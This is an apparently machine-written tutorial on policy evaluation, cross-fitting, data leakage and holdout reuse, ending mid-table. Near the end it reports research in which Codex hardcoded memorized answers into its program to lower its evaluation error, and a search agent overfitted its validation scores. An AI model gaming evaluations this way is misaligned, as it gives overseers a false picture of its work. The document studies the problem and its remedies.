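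Estimating the probabilities also requires the log to record everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. If shop staff gave discounts to customers who seemed eager to buy, and the log does not record that eagerness, no model can recover the right weights from the log.

### What auxiliary-level cross-fitting removes

The outcome model and the probability model are auxiliary models, which the analyst needs only for the evaluation. A flexible model fitted on the same records used for the evaluation partly memorizes them, so its prediction for each person leans towards that person's outcome. The prediction error y − f is then too small, and the doubly robust estimator corrects too little. If the model reproduces every logged outcome exactly, the correction is zero and the estimator reduces to model-based evaluation.

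*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) uses cross-fitting to remove this overfitting. The rotation works as before but applies only to the auxiliary models, so a person's outcome never affects the prediction for that person.

They show with an artificial example that even slight overfitting can matter. For each of N records, the prediction equals the correct value plus a fraction of the gap between that value and the person's own outcome. The fraction is 1/N^(½−ε), where ε is a small positive number. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, it is only 2.5%, so the model looks excellent. But each prediction is shifted towards that person's own outcome, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. The resulting bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error as the data grow, and eventually dominates it. In their simulation,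 two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

Cross-fitting does not remove all errors in the auxiliary models. Flexible models use regularization, which limits how closely they follow the data and biases their predictions even on new records. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore combine cross-fitting with an estimator in which small errors in the auxiliary models have little effect. The doubly robust estimator has this property because its bias depends on the product of the errors of two auxiliary models. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) gives examples in which cross-fitting brought little benefit with estimators that lack this property, while estimators that have it often gave unreliable results without cross-fitting.

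This theory concerns a quantity fixed in advance, such as the average effect of a treatment or the value of a given policy. It does not address the optimism that arises when the outcomes used to evaluate a policy also influence which policy the analyst evaluates. In the ten-policy experiment, the estimates are plain averages with no auxiliary models, so auxiliary-level cross-fitting does not change them, and the optimism of 0.077 remains.

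### Which steps need separate data

For IPW with known probabilities, two samples are enough, one to learn the policy and one to evaluate it. The doubly robust estimator needs no third sample, since the outcome model can be fitted to the sample used to learn the policy.

An analyst who estimates the probabilities usually fits both auxiliary models on the same training folds. The models' errors may then be correlated, which can make the product of errors larger. In *crossfit*, Peyrot and Petit (2026) describe software that can train the models on separate folds instead. Each model then has fewer records to train on, and researchers are still studying when using separate folds is worthwhile.

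Model-based evaluation needs more separation because nothing corrects its predictions. If one model both guides the choice of policy and evaluates it, the evaluation repeats the overestimates that drove the choice. Bastani and colleagues describe the most effective split as one with four samples:

1. Fit a model of outcomes for choosing the policy.
2. Choose the policy using that model's predictions for a second sample.
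3. Fit a new model of outcomes on a third sample.
4. Average the new model's predictions for the chosen policy over a fourth sample.

Separating the second and third steps keeps the evaluating model's noise independent of the policy. The first two steps can share data without biasing the evaluation, but an overfitted model may then lead to a worse choice of policy. Splitting 4,000 records into four equal samples leaves only 1,000 for each step. Even with this split, the estimate is unbiased only if the evaluating model's predictions are unbiased for the actions the policy selects, which Bastani and colleagues consider a very strong assumption.

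An evaluation can be optimistic even when the policy is fixed in advance. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, consider a ride-hailing company whose price incentives change the cost of matching drivers with riders. The value of an incentive policy depends on the cheapest matching the company can find under it. An analyst who calculates that matching from estimated costs will tend to pick pairs whose costs are underestimated, so the estimated total is too low on average, even if each cost estimate is unbiased. Cross-fitting the cost model does not by itself remove this optimizer's curse.

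### When the policy comes from the evaluation data

Li tested learning a policy on the evaluation data and then cross-fitting only the outcome model. This made the optimism worse in all eight settings with known effects, increasing the average absolute bias by 16% to 36% compared with an ordinary doubly robust estimate. Policy-level cross-fitting instead produced the 58% to 92% reduction reported earlier, measured against its own estimand.

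A more careful outcome model can make the estimate worse, as a small example shows. Suppose two actions are equally good for everyone, and each person in the log had received one or the other with probability 0.5. Every outcome is either 14 or 6, with equal probability, so every policy is worth 10. An extreme learning method keeps a person's logged action if the outcome was 14 and switches to the other action if it was 6.

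The resulting policy agrees with the log for half the people. All of them were lucky, and each has a weight of 2. The other half have a weight of zero, so they contribute only their predictions.

| Outcome model | Prediction for a lucky person | Term for a lucky person | Term for the others | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the same records | 12 | 12 + 2 × (14 − 12) = 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Cross-fitted | 10 | 10 + 2 × (14 − 10) = 18 | 10 | 14 |

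The cross-fitted model correctly predicts 10 for everyone, so the estimate includes all of the luck in the selected outcomes. The overfitted model's predictions already include part of that luck, which makes the correction smaller and reduces the optimism. Cross-fitting the model therefore raises the optimism from 3 to 4. If the analyst instead learned the policy for each person from other people's records, it would match the logged decisions equally often for lucky and unlucky people, and the estimate would average 10.

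Li derives the difference between the two estimates for any data set. When a record has a positive weight, its logged action is the new policy's action, so f(x, a) and f(x, π(x)) are the same. Each doubly robust term can therefore be rewritten as

W × y + (1 − W) × f( x, π(x) ).

The first part does not involve the model, so it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Write f₁ for the model fitted on the same records and f₂ for the cross-fitted one. Then

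estimate with f₁ − estimate with f₂ = (1/n) × the sum of (1 − W) × [ f₁( x, π(x) ) − f₂( x, π(x) ) ].

In the example, each lucky person contributes (1 − 2) × (12 − 10) = −2 and everyone else contributes zero, so the average is −1, which equals 13 − 14.

If the weights average one for people with the same features and the cross-fitted predictions are unrelated to the weights, the average difference equals −Cov(W, f₁). Cross-fitting therefore increases the estimate if the overfitted predictions are higher where the weights are larger. The identity is exact, but it does not determine the size of the covariance. Li found the covariance negligible in a simple theoretical case, so the 16% to 36% measured in particular settings is not a general rule.

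The result does not depend entirely on using similar models for the policy and the evaluation. When Li used different types of model for the two, cross-fitting the outcome model still increased the bias on four of five data sets and made almost no difference on the fifth. Li also used records of 11,400 pairs of same-sex twins, with being the heavier twin as the action and survival through the first year as the outcome. Both twins' outcomes are known, so the comparison needed no simulated outcomes, although two twins are not the same person under two treatments. The ordinary estimate was 6% too high. Auxiliary-level cross-fitting increased the bias by about 25%, and policy-level cross-fitting reduced it by about 95%, measured against its own estimand.

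The benchmark used only synthetic logs, in which every action had a known probability of at least 0.02, so the results do not show how large the effect would be in a real log. Seven of the eight settings also share one set of features. On three data sets from randomized experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, the ordinary estimate had no noticeable optimism.

An analyst can remove both own-record overfitting and optimism from the choice of policy in one rotation through the folds. For each fold, they learn the policy and fit the auxiliary models on the other folds, then calculate the doubly robust terms on the fold left out. They then average all the terms. As always with policy-level cross-fitting, this changes the estimand.

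### Learning a policy whose gain a holdout can confirm

An unbiased estimate may still be too noisy to show that a new policy is better than the old one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* addresses this while the policy is being learned, by searching for policies that balance a large expected gain with a high z-score (the estimated gain divided by its standard error).

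The method allows policies that assign actions with probabilities. The IPW weight is then the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's, and the estimated gain over the old policy is

(1/n) × the sum of (W − 1) × y.

If the new policy leaves a person's probabilities unchanged, W is 1 and that person adds neither gain nor noise. The analyst can therefore concentrate the changes on people for whom the expected benefit is large relative to the noise.

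Suppose there is a single treatment, and let t be a person's expected treatment effect and v the variance of its inverse-probability-weighted (IPW) estimate. To get the highest expected z-score, the analyst shifts each person's treatment probability in proportion to t/v until someone's probability reaches zero or one. Shifting further increases the expected gain but lowers the z-score. The expected gain is highest when everyone receives the action with the best expected outcome.

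Suppose a randomized experiment with two equally likely arms has 200 people in its holdout. Treatment raises everyone's average outcome from −0.1 to 0.1. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 for half the people and 0.5 for the other half.

| Policy | Gain over the experiment's random assignment | Expected z-score | Chance of a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.100 | 1.79 | 43% |
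| Treat everyone in the less noisy half, and 62.5% of the others | 0.0625 | 2.24 | 61% |

The second policy gives up more than a third of the gain for a better chance of confirming that there is a gain. This makes sense if the organisation will only adopt a policy that passes a significance test. If it must choose one of the two whatever the test shows, treating everyone is better.

The paper applied the method to an experiment in which a US pharmacy chain sent patients one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. A model trained on 474,667 patients predicted that giving each patient the message with the best predicted outcome would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The IPW estimate of the increase from the other 203,429 patients was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The new method produced a policy that gave about half the patients a fixed message and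 chose at random among a few messages for the rest. Its estimated increase was similar, but significant at the 5% level. A more cautious policy, which randomized for everyone, had an estimated increase about half as large that was significant at the 1% level.

The method does not stop the model from being too optimistic, and the model's predictions for the new policies were also far above the IPW estimates. The paper also evaluated a range of policies on the holdout and chose these two by their results, so their statistical significance is probably somewhat overstated. An analyst should choose one policy before using the holdout, and the paper gives a rule for doing so based on the smallest worthwhile gain and the required z-score.

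## Keeping the parts of the data independent

A random split makes the holdout independent of the choice only if the records are independent, and often they are not. One customer makes many visits, everyone at a site has the same manager, and outcomes measured over overlapping weeks are affected by the same events. If related records end up on both sides of the split, some of the chance variation that influenced the choice also appears in the holdout, a problem machine-learning researchers call leakage.

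The optimism that remains depends on how strongly the two parts are correlated. Suppose that all the policies are equally good, their errors are normal and independent of each other, and the parts are equal halves. As before, s is the standard error of a policy's estimate in one half, and m is the average highest of as many standard normal draws as there are policies. Let ρ be the correlation between the same policy's estimates in the two halves. The winner's estimate averages ms in the first half, and the holdout repeats a fraction ρ of it:

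remaining optimism = ρms.

### A shock shared by everyone at a site

Suppose the organisation instead assigns the ten useless policies to whole sites, so that each policy's 400 people are spread across eight sites of 50. Everyone at a site shares a shock, such as a staff shortage during the trial. These shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 across sites, and individual outcomes vary around them with a standard deviation of 1.

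If the analyst splits by record, each half contains 25 people from each of a policy's eight sites. The site shocks are the same in both halves and add 0.2²/8 = 0.005 to the variance of the policy's estimate. Individual noise differs between the halves and adds 1/200 = 0.005. The estimate's standard deviation s is therefore √0.010 = 0.1, the correlation ρ between the halves is 0.005/0.010 = 0.5, and the remaining optimism is 0.5 × 1.54 × 0.1 = 0.077.

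If the analyst splits by site, each half contains four whole sites per policy. The shocks in the holdout then don't appear in the other half, so ρ and the optimism are both zero.

| People per site | Optimism, no split | Optimism, split by record | Optimism, split by site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.133 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0 |

Recruiting more people at the same sites makes the split by record less useful. The extra people reduce the individual noise, which is the only noise this split separates, but not the shocks.

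The confidence interval is also wrong. An analyst who treats the 200 held-out people as independent calculates a standard error of 0.072 and finds a significant gain in about 24% of experiments, instead of 2.5%. Under the split by site, the true standard error is 0.122, which the analyst has to estimate from the variation between sites. With four held-out sites for the chosen policy, the 95% interval extends about 0.39 to either side. Pooling the variation between sites across all ten policies reduces this to about 0.25. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) points out that the effective sample size depends on the number of independent clusters, so dividing them into folds can leave very few in each.

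The shuffling check described earlier would miss this leak. Shuffling outcomes among all the records spreads each site's shock over every policy, so the estimated gain averages zero even though the real analysis is biased. The analyst should instead reassign the policies among whole sites and rerun the analysis. In the example, splitting by record would then give an average gain of about 0.077.

Testing all ten policies at every site, on randomly chosen people, avoids most of the problem. A site's shock then affects all ten alike, so it does not change which one wins, just as noise from a shared control group does not. Only shocks specific to one policy at one site can still leak between the parts of the data.

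### When related records may stay in both parts

Correlation between the parts does not always bias cross-validation. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove for squared error that cross-validation of a prediction model is unbiased if the held-out records are related to the training records in the same way as future cases will be related to the data. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends this result to other measures of loss.

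Suppose a model predicts outcomes for new people in the same cities that supplied the data. If the city effects persist, using them improves the predictions, and a random split measures that improvement correctly. But if the effects have changed by the time the model is used, a random split makes the model look too accurate.

When a policy chooses a separate action for each site, the right way to split the data depends on whether a site's response to an action lasts. A lasting response is part of the policy's value, so the analyst can split the records within each site. Splitting by site would leave no data for choosing the held-out sites' actions. If the response is temporary, the analyst needs to split by time.

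However, lasting shocks would not justify a split by record in the ten-policy example. The shocks there belong to the sites and are unrelated to the policies, so extending the winning policy to all 80 sites would not give the other sites the good luck of its original eight.

### Several records from one person

When one person supplies many records, a flexible model can learn to recognise the person. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, measured the effect on models that diagnose schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers often cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and split the segments at random. On a data set of 28 people, half of them patients, an ensemble of decision trees was right 97% of the time under such a split and 65% of the time when each person's segments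 were kept together. Guessing would be right half the time. A large pre-trained model also scored higher under random splits, by an average of 22.5 percentage points over three data sets.

*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, overly smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes among the signs of this leak. A more reliable check is to run the same method under both kinds of split. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites such a comparison on brain scans, in which accuracy was 94% when researchers split the data by image slice but 66% when they split it by person.

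A policy learned from repeated customer visits can go wrong in the same way. A discount may look effective because a few customers who received it always spend a lot, and their other visits in the holdout will seem to confirm the effect. Putting all of a person's records in the same part prevents this. If people in a household or at a site also share noise, the analyst should split by that larger unit.

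Keeping related observations in the same part requires an identifier. *MalariaNet* describes a data set of 27,558 cell images from about 200 patient slides. Researchers usually split it by cell, although every filename contains the slide's identifier. But Roth (2026) notes in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that most public benchmark data sets lose their identifier columns before publication.

### Overlapping time windows

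Suppose a company makes one decision a day and measures each outcome over 30 days, starting on the day of the decision. Outcomes from consecutive decisions then share 29 of their 30 days. A random split puts many consecutive decisions in different parts of the data, so a lucky week affects both the choice of policy and its evaluation. When this happens, the estimated value typically falls sharply if the analyst replaces random folds with blocks of time.

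Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed for financial data in 2017, uses blocks of time as folds and leaves gaps around the one being evaluated. With six folds of 60 days, the evaluation of days 121 to 180 works like this:

1. Find the period that the evaluated outcomes cover. The last decision is on day 180 and its outcome runs to day 209, so the period is days 121 to 209.
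2. Purge the training data of every decision whose own outcome overlaps that period. This removes days 92 to 120 and days 181 to 209.
3. Add an embargo, a further gap after the evaluated period, in case its events have delayed effects. An embargo of 5% of the data removes another 18 days.
4. Learn the policy on the remaining 224 days and evaluate it on the 60 days held out.

The analyst repeats this for each fold and averages the results. Purging removes overlap in the outcomes, but a shock that fades slowly can outlast the gap, and the embargo covers only the period after the evaluated block. The gap on each side should therefore be at least as long as the outcome window plus the time shocks typically last.

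Purged cross-validation still uses later data to choose policies that it evaluates on earlier data. Walk-forward evaluation avoids this by choosing each policy using only earlier data, but it follows a single historical sequence, so its estimate is noisier. Combinatorial purged cross-validation holds out several blocks at a time. With six blocks and two held out, it produces 15 splits, which the analyst can combine into five sequences of evaluations that each cover all six blocks. These sequences reuse the same 360 days, so they are not five independent tests.

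The size of the leak varies a lot between data sets. Roth compared random folds with walk-forward evaluation, using training sets of equal size, and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, random folds raised AUC by 0.023 on average, but they raised it in only 57% of the data sets. They did not raise it on 92 currency data sets, where past prices are little help in predicting future ones.

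### Duplicates and features computed from all the data

If a share d of the holdout consists of copies of records from the first part, ρ equals d. In the original ten-policy experiment, where the winner's estimate averaged 0.109 in the first half, 10% duplicates would leave an optimism of 0.011. Duplicates can cause more optimism than this with flexible learning methods, because these methods can memorize individual records. Roth found that duplicates inflated the results of unrestricted decision trees much more than those of logistic regression.

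Leakage between the parts of the data shows up as much better performance on held-out records that closely resemble a training record than on other held-out records. Analysts should remove exact copies before splitting and keep groups of near-duplicates, such as edited versions of one text, in the same part. They should also split before oversampling, which copies records from a rare group to balance the data.

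Features computed from the whole data set leak in the same way as the preprocessing mistakes described earlier. Suppose an analyst predicts each customer's spending from the average spending in their postcode. In a postcode with five customers, each customer's own spending counts for a fifth of that average. Roth found that computing this kind of feature, called a target encoding, on all the data raised AUC by 0.021 on average, while rescaling features that way made almost no difference. Selecting features on all the data had little effect when there were few of them, but raised AUC by 0.018 when the number of features exceeded a tenth of the number of records.

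Here the analyst can keep the same unit of splitting and only needs to compute such features from the training part alone, as with other preprocessing. The estimate drops when the features are recomputed this way, which also reveals the leak.

Peyrot and Petit automate a related check in their cross-fitting software. Their test labels every record with its fold, has each model output the folds it was trained on, and stops if the evaluation fold is among them. This catches reused records, but it can't detect when two different records come from the same person.

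### How often leakage affects published results

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated its table in May 2024. Neither figure measures how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

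These counts also do not show how many conclusions were wrong. To find out, someone has to correct the error and repeat the analysis, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for civil war prediction. Four papers had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression. All four contained leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantively better.

More recent reviews differ on how common leakage is. Racz and Csukly found it in about 65% of 95 schizophrenia studies. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it examined on security research with large language models, where a model may have seen the test cases during its original training. But *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as low-risk.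 Those ratings rely on what the studies reported, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that reviewers who read only the papers miss errors in the code.

### Correlated units and auxiliary models

Related records may not need to be kept together when fitting auxiliary models. According to *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, the standard advice for data that follow the same units over time is to keep each unit's whole history in one fold. But Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026) prove in *On the Use of Cross-Fitting in Causal Machine Learning with Correlated Units* that random folds can be enough.

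Let f be a record's doubly robust term when the auxiliary models are exactly right, and f̂ the same term with the fitted models. The error of the estimate has three parts:

- **Sampling noise**, which would remain even with perfect auxiliary models.
- **Model bias**, the expected value of f̂ − f for the evaluation records, given the training records.
- **Evaluation noise**, the difference between the actual average of f̂ − f in the evaluation records and that expected value.

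Cross-fitting has to deal only with the evaluation noise, which becomes small as the fitted models approach the correct ones. If each record is correlated with at most c others, the variance of this noise is at most about (1 + c)/n times the average squared size of f̂ − f. Correlation therefore increases the noise by a limited factor, which improving the models eventually outweighs. With sites of 50 people and a typical size of 0.02 for f̂ − f, the bound is 50 × 0.0004/n = 0.02/n. By comparison, the variance from sampling noise is at least 1/n if the doubly robust terms have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlations are positive.

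The theorem requires the models' errors to shrink fast enough and the correlation to be weak enough for averages to be approximately normal in large samples. For clustered data, it also requires cluster sizes to stay bounded as the sample grows. The theorem does not cover perfectly correlated records, including exact duplicates. In simulations with two overlapping kinds of cluster, random folds had less bias and variance in small samples than a scheme that kept both kinds apart. Random folds also did better on network data than a method that dropped correlated units from training, and about as well on time series as folds with gaps. *Neighborhood Stability in Double/Debiased Machine Learning with Dependent Data* (2025) also warns that excluding nearby records can discard much of the data.

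The theorem does not control the model bias, which needs a separate assumption. If the training records contain information about the noise in the evaluation records, that information enters the model bias. Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, found reason for caution in data on 258,352 online job postings from 24,923 employers. When Shimizu split the data by posting instead of by employer, the share of variation in pay explained by three tree-based auxiliary models rose from about 35% to about 76%. Their estimates of how pay affects the time to fill a job changed little, but the standard errors became suspiciously small. With linear auxiliary models, the estimates themselves changed substantially. Shimizu kept each employer's postings together for the main results.

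Even where the theorem applies, it does not cover the value of a chosen policy. The proof relies on the fitted models approaching a fixed target, so that the leak is multiplied by a difference that shrinks to zero. When several policies are nearly tied, the choice does not settle on one of them, and the leak includes all the noise in the estimate of the winning policy's value.

Quadrupling the number of sites in the site example reduces the optimism under a split by record from 0.077 to 0.038, but it also reduces the standard error of a policy's estimate in one half of the data from 0.1 to 0.05. The optimism is still 77% of the standard error, and adding sites will never make it negligible relative to that error while the policies are tied.

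Balkus and colleagues limit their result to auxiliary models. They accept Rabinowicz and Rosset's finding that correlation biases estimates of performance on new data, and they note that standard errors still need adjusting. An analyst who fixed the policy in advance can therefore consider random folds for the auxiliary models, with standard errors calculated by site. If the analyst learns the policy from the same data, each site should stay within a single fold, and the auxiliary models can use the same folds.

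## Using the same holdout many times

A holdout gives an unbiased estimate for the first policy evaluated on it, but not for later policies influenced by that result. Suppose an analyst scores a model on the holdout, changes a setting, scores it again and keeps the better version. The analyst has then used the holdout to select the model, so the chosen version's score is optimistic even if no holdout records enter the training set. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

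People who build prediction models routinely reuse holdouts, and software agents that run their own experiments can reuse one hundreds of times in a single search. Most of the evidence on reuse therefore concerns models, prompts and programs. The same arithmetic applies to these as to policies, with a candidate's accuracy on new cases in place of a policy's value.

### How large the optimism can get

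If 1,000 candidates guess independently at random on a holdout of 1,000 yes-or-no items, each has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate scores about 55.1% on average.

This analyst only picks from a list, but one who uses the scores to build a new candidate can get a much more misleading result. Suppose the analyst reverses the answers of every candidate that scored below 50%, then creates a new candidate that answers each item by majority vote. After the reversals, the 1,000 candidates are right on 51.26% of the holdout items on average. For any one item, the number of correct votes exceeds 500 by an average of 12.6, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The majority is therefore right on about 79% of the holdout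 items, although it will be right on only 50% of new ones.

| Number of guessing candidates | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

The number of times an analyst can safely reuse a holdout therefore depends on what they do with the results. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) traces the theory of holdout reuse to work published in 2014 and 2015, which proposed ways to restore a reused holdout's guarantees and proved limits on what any such method can achieve.

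### Why the effect is usually smaller

Real candidates are usually related. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are variants of one guessing model, and each changes a random 5% of that model's answers. Most of the luck in their scores is then shared, so the best variant scores about 52.2% on average instead of 55.1%. Scores also vary less when accuracy is high. On 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points at 90% accuracy, compared with 1.58 at 50%.

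*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews evidence that such factors matter in practice. Horia Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that the models people submit to benchmarks make very similar predictions, and proved tighter error bounds for that case. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting a test set is harder when each item has many possible answers. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Models often score lower on newly collected test sets, but reuse does not seem to be the main reason.

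Coarse feedback also helps. To construct the majority vote above, the analyst must know which side of 50% each candidate fell on. If the analyst learns only whether a new candidate beats the best so far, 1,000 guessing candidates produce about seven improvements (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 = 7.5), which is far too little information to decide which votes to reverse. The best single candidate still scores 55.1%, so coarse feedback stops errors from compounding but does not remove the optimism from picking the highest score.

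### A third part, limited answers and a budget of looks

The simplest remedy is to split the data into three parts. The analyst trains on the first part, compares candidates on the second as often as needed, and evaluates the final choice once on the third. The proof for a single split then applies if we treat the first two parts together as the data used for choosing.

*SoL-Pi* (2026) followed this design in an automated search for ways to make AI agents use fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). The researchers fixed the metrics and tolerances before the search and kept one benchmark, EdgeBench, for the final check. They rejected any candidate that failed the check and did not optimize further in response, since that would have made the check part of the search. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) enforces the separation in software. Its agents see only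 validation results for 100 steps, and then the framework runs one test of the version that did best in validation.

When there is too little data for a third part, the analyst can limit what the holdout reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. It compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. That year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the best one so far.

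Bertran and colleagues analyse a stricter version of the Ladder that answers only "improved" or "not improved". Their guarantee comes from counting. Hold the training data and random seeds fixed, and suppose the holdout can send the analyst only M different sequences of answers. The search can then end in at most M different models. If every error lies between 0 and 1 and the holdout has n items, then with probability 1 − δ all M estimates are within

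√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of the truth. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, this gives ±4.3 points for one candidate and ±7.3 points for a fixed list of 1,000.

In the one-bit version, M is the number of ways the improvements can fall among the queries. The first model always counts as an improvement, so with T queries there are "T − 1 choose j − 1" ways to reach the jth improvement. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements. With 5,000 items, the guarantee is ±2.4 points at the first improvement and ±4.7 at the seventh, and it holds for all seven at once. A sharper formula for classification tasks narrowed the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the data set and checkpoint.

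Together, these limits cap how much the analyst can use the holdout. The analyst must set them before the search and stop when either is reached, because otherwise the number of possible answers is unknown.

### Research agents and their final choice

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions. An agent writes and scores many solutions, then submits one. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) examined how much performance is lost in this final choice. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking the submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

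That figure is an upper bound on the gain from choosing better among the same solutions, because picking a solution by its test score and then reporting that score is itself subject to the optimizer's curse.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed how their agent, AIRA₂, evaluates solutions. In earlier systems, agents scored themselves on validation splits of their own making. AIRA₂ divides the labelled data once and uses the same division in every run:

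- 80% for training, which the agent can see.
- 10% for guiding the search. A separate program scores each solution and returns only the score, never the labels.
- 10% for choosing the final solution after the search ends.

They tested the system on 30 competitions with three runs each. Their main measure was percentile rank, the agent's simulated position on a competition's leaderboard, where 100 is the best. With the new protocol, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When agents scored themselves, it was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. The paper's text gives somewhat smaller gains than these figures imply, 13.0 and 18.4 points.

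The third part of the data contributed little to this improvement. Choosing the final solution on the 10% that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%, and test performance kept rising either way. The protocol's results came within about four points of those from choosing by test score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, caused the decline that earlier work had called overfitting. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

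Noise can itself cause optimism, though. When each solution is scored on its own random split, some score well by chance, and the search keeps those. With a fixed split, the solutions share much of the noise, as treatments do when they are compared with the same control group. The protocol also hid the labels and prevented faulty scoring code from reporting perfect results. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

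### A search that overfitted six models

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, give a much clearer case of a search exhausting its validation data. They wanted to estimate an AI model's score on a long benchmark of computer tasks by running only some of the tasks, so they asked a coding agent to find a method that selects 32 of the 107 tasks and predicts the full score from them.

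The agent had results from six models. To score a method, the researchers fitted it to five models and measured its error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been held out once. The agent saw only this validation error. The researchers also measured each method's error on a seventh model, which they kept out of the search.

| | Error at the start | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, six models | 2.43 points | 0.01 points |
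| Held-out seventh model | 3.90 points | 4.00 points |

The search tried only 34 methods, and each validation score came from a fit that left out the model being evaluated. Rotating the left-out model protected each method from overfitting, but the same six scores guided every revision, so the choice between methods could still overfit. The 107 tasks may also make the dataset seem larger than it was, because the aim was to predict results for a new model, and for that purpose there were only six observations.

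One held-out model is too few to measure precisely how well the final method works, and the change from 3.90 to 4.00 could easily be noise. Still, its error is enough to show that the near-perfect validation result did not carry over. Errors measured on small samples of models are unstable. With the main method that Aggarwal and colleagues developed for another benchmark, the average error across nine models was 2.2 points with 50 selected tasks, but 4.4 with 49 and 4.2 with 51.

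### When an agent can read the answers

An agent that sees the evaluation records can write the answers into its program, as well as choose candidates that scored well by chance. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write software that identifies which Quran verses a person has recited. Each agent made three attempts, with the same instructions and 258 evaluation recordings. The agents kept a change only if it lowered the total error.

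Codex's average error was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. But each of Codex's final programs contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. These numbers were largely memorized answers to individual recordings.

In a second study, the researchers added a held-out test set and told the agents about it. They also removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorization stopped, and Codex lost its large lead on the training data. Its error in finding and separating verses was still lower on the held-out recordings, at 0.085 compared with 0.121, so the memorized answers had exaggerated a real advantage. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, they could not tell which one stopped the memorization.

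### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, scoring it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score rises. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of the reported progress is real. In their main experiments, a Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each round. The loop scored versions on the same items for 20 rounds, keeping the best new version if it beat the current one. They checked the results on 600 other items.

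Accepting only measured gains adds to the usual optimism, because most proposals are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the setting. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by one standard error. Its measured effect is still positive 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop records an average gain of about half a standard error, which overstates the true effect by 1.53 standard errors. With four such rewrites and independent noise, at least one looks like an improvement in half of all rounds.

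In a preregistered study with eight runs per setting, the loops' final scores on the selection items were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. On Banking77, a task of classifying bank customers' questions, the score on 16 items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

The problem also occurs with more complex procedures and better starting points. Hu and Tang also started a newer Qwen model from instructions that already worked well, and tested GEPA, a published optimizer that rewrites prompts and keeps the version with the best validation score. The second task, TREC, is to classify questions by type.

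| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
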